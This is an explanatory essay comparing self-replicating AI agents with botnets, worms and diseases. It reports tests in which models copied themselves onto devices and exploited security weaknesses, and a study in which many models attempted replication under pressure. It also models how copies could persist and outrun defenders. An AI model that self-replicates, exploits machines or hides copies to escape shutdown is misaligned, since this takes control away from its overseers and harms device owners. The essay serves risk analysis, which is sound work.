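*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests for Anthropic on much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter model (parameters are the numbers in the weights) across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It ran at 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. In a separate test on eight simulated Android devices, GLM-5.2, a larger model, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole copying cycle, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman write that stronger models can also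 complete the cycle. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that "the experiment was engineered to succeed", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The simulated devices required no login, and the researchers told the agents to spread. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. Kurtzer is right about this test, which measured copying rather than breaking in. The objection applies less to Air and colleagues' work, where the agents found and exploited security weaknesses on their own. Neither team tested agents against actively defended machines.

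A model that can replicate itself will not necessarily try to. Air and colleagues report that the UK institute saw no model attempt it unprompted, but in another study they cite, more than half of the models tested attempted it when researchers put them under pressure to keep a service running.

### Emotet: back within ten months

Emotet was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. It spread through emails with malicious attachments or links, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. It had infected at least 1.6 million devices when police from several countries seized its servers in January 2021, according to The Hacker News (2022). On 25 April, police removed the program from infected computers by remote command. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that Emotet returned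 almost ten months after the takedown, which was less than seven months after the removal. CenturyLink's *Emotet Redux* reports that by March 2022, four months after its return, it had infected about 130,000 machines in 179 countries. That is about 8% of the earlier figure.

Most of the new Emotet network probably didn't grow from computers the police had missed. NetSec.News' *Emotet is Once Again the Biggest Malware Threat* explains that TrickBot, another malicious program, was installing Emotet on computers. Emotet had distributed TrickBot before the takedown. The closest parallel among the diseases is probably the rhodesiense form of sleeping sickness, which can disappear from people and return from animals.

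Unlike a parasite, Emotet also had owners who wanted it back. There is no sign that the police had cut back their work, so Emotet is poor evidence about relaxed surveillance. It is better evidence that cleaning infected machines isn't enough if the operators and a second network survive. A quiet period didn't prove success, since Boyarchuk et al. (2023) note that Emotet had gone inactive before, in the summer of 2019, for unexplained reasons.

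### Conficker: a worm without an owner

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009 a third of machines still lacked the patch. A coalition of companies and researchers then seized the internet addresses from which infected machines collected their instructions, and the criminals largely lost control. But the worm could spread without instructions, and Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* reports that it was on more than six million systems in the spring of 2010.

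Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tracked the decline of the Conficker worm through seized addresses that infected machines were still contacting every day. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, and nearly a million machines were still infected about four years later. In the median country the number fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. At that rate, six million infections would fall to one million in just under four years, which is roughly what happened. Going from one million to the last machine would take another 30 years.

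Six countries had national centres that helped people clean their computers, but the Conficker worm didn't decline measurably faster there. Asghari and colleagues suggest that internet providers may have ignored the infections because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous and cleaning up cost money. Malaria budgets similarly shrink as cases fall. Ignoring the infections would have been a mistake, because between 6 and 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more serious threat, also appeared in Conficker's records.

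Counting infections was as difficult as it is for malaria. An infected computer's address can change every day, so a weekly count of addresses would greatly exaggerate the problem in Germany, where addresses change daily, compared with the Netherlands. The standard epidemic model fitted the curves reasonably well, but Asghari and colleagues rejected it because it assumes that no machine catches the worm twice, although some companies were reinfected repeatedly. In some countries, very different parameter values also fitted the data equally well. A good fit to an epidemic curve is therefore weak evidence that software spreads for the same reasons as disease.

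Conficker persisted but did not resurge. The number of infected computers fell slowly even though many owners did nothing, probably because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines and people were gradually replacing old ones. That resembles the effect of economic development on malaria.

### Can a few copies restart the spread?

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply a population equation to AI agents. N is the number of active agents, q is the chance that one agent's attempt to add others succeeds, and κ is the average number that a success adds. Each attempt takes a time τ, during which a fraction μ of the agents is lost, for example because defenders shut them down. Then

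τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if κq is greater than μ, which is the earlier growth formula in different symbols, with Rc = κq/μ. Suppose an attempt takes a day, succeeds 5% of the time and adds one agent. If defenders remove 10% of the agents a day, Rc is 0.5 and the population shrinks. If they remove only 4%, Rc is 1.25 and the population doubles about every 69 days. On these assumptions, regrowth after relaxed policing works just as it does for malaria.

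The result changes if agents cooperate. Suppose a single agent succeeds 2% of the time, but 20 agents working together succeed 5% of the time and add 20 more. If defenders remove 5% a day, a group of fewer than 20 shrinks and a larger one grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Once defenders got the population below the threshold, they could expect it to die out if they kept removing agents at the same rate. A malaria programme would still need to keep Rc below 1, however few cases remained. But the effect also means that testing a few agents can't show that a thousand would be safe.

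Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, and it contains no measured values for real agents. It assumes that a larger population doesn't run short of computers or attract more attention from defenders, either of which would slow growth.

### Days instead of months

Software can spread far faster than any of the three diseases. The table compares how long each would take to grow a thousandfold, about ten doublings.

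| What is spreading | Doubling time | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping sickness, 1.5 new infections per patient | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Yaws on Lihir, after its low point | 10 months | 8 years |
| Malaria in Sri Lanka, 1967–68 | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| Emotet, February to March 2022 | about a month | 10 months |
| Small AI models on household devices, forecast | about 3 days | a month |
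| Qwen3.6-27B at its test success rate | 2.4 hours | a day |

The Emotet row uses the security company Check Point's estimate of the share of organisations infected, as reported by NetSec.News. Zhou and Freeman forecast only a doubling time "of days", so the three days used here are an assumption. The last row is an upper bound rather than a forecast, and assumes one attempt an hour, a 33% success rate and an endless supply of machines as easy to enter as the test servers.

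Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In ten days, malaria that doubles every 60 days grows by 12%, while an AI that doubles every three days grows tenfold. Monthly reports are adequate for malaria but would be too slow for the AI. Speed may help defenders, though, because a fast outbreak would probably become obvious before a government had time to cut the budget again, whereas sleeping sickness can spread for a decade without alarming anybody. This advantage disappears if the copies spread slowly or stay inactive.

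### Where copies could survive

A stored but inactive copy of a model would resemble a latent yaws infection, since it would do nothing a security team could notice. It would last indefinitely, whereas people with latent yaws eventually recover, relapse or die. This comparison is an inference, because nobody has yet searched for hidden copies after a suppression campaign.

Hidden copies of an open-weight model hardly matter, because anyone can download the original. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the first machine. A defender who removed every running copy would be like a country that has eliminated malaria but still receives infected travellers. Somebody could start a new copy at any time, as Emotet's operators did, so lasting safety would depend on keeping Rc below 1.

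The largest models have a much smaller reservoir. Their developers keep the weights private, and Nolan reports that models this large have to run in data centres, where developers can monitor them and shut them down. A stolen copy would still need a data centre to run in.

### Patches and computing power

Computers don't acquire immunity by recovering from an infection. A cleaned machine is as vulnerable as before unless somebody fixes the flaw, which is partly why Conficker kept reinfecting company networks. Lost immunity therefore can't cause self-replicating software to rebound.

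A patch is like a vaccine that one company can send to millions of machines at once and whose protection doesn't fade. Malaria programmes have nothing comparable. But Conficker survived for years on machines whose owners hadn't installed the patch, much as the yaws campaigns missed some of the people who most needed treatment. A patch also fixes only one flaw. Qwen3.6-27B used a different weakness on each of the three machines it entered, so a single patch would probably do less against an AI worm than one did against Conficker.

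Computing power is currently the strongest limit on AI replicators. Qwen3.6-27B needs a powerful graphics processor, and Air and colleagues note that few servers on the open internet have one. Renting a machine with one costs $1 to $2 an hour, so 1,000 copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. The copies would have to earn that money or steal the computing power. The TV boxes avoid this cost, but 15 of them together ran only one very slow copy.

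This limit is likely to weaken as smaller models become more capable. Conficker had fewer machines to infect as old computers were gradually replaced, but better models and more widespread graphics processors would give AI replicators more places to run. Policing that held Rc below 1 for one generation of models might therefore be too weak for the next, even if nobody had cut the budget.
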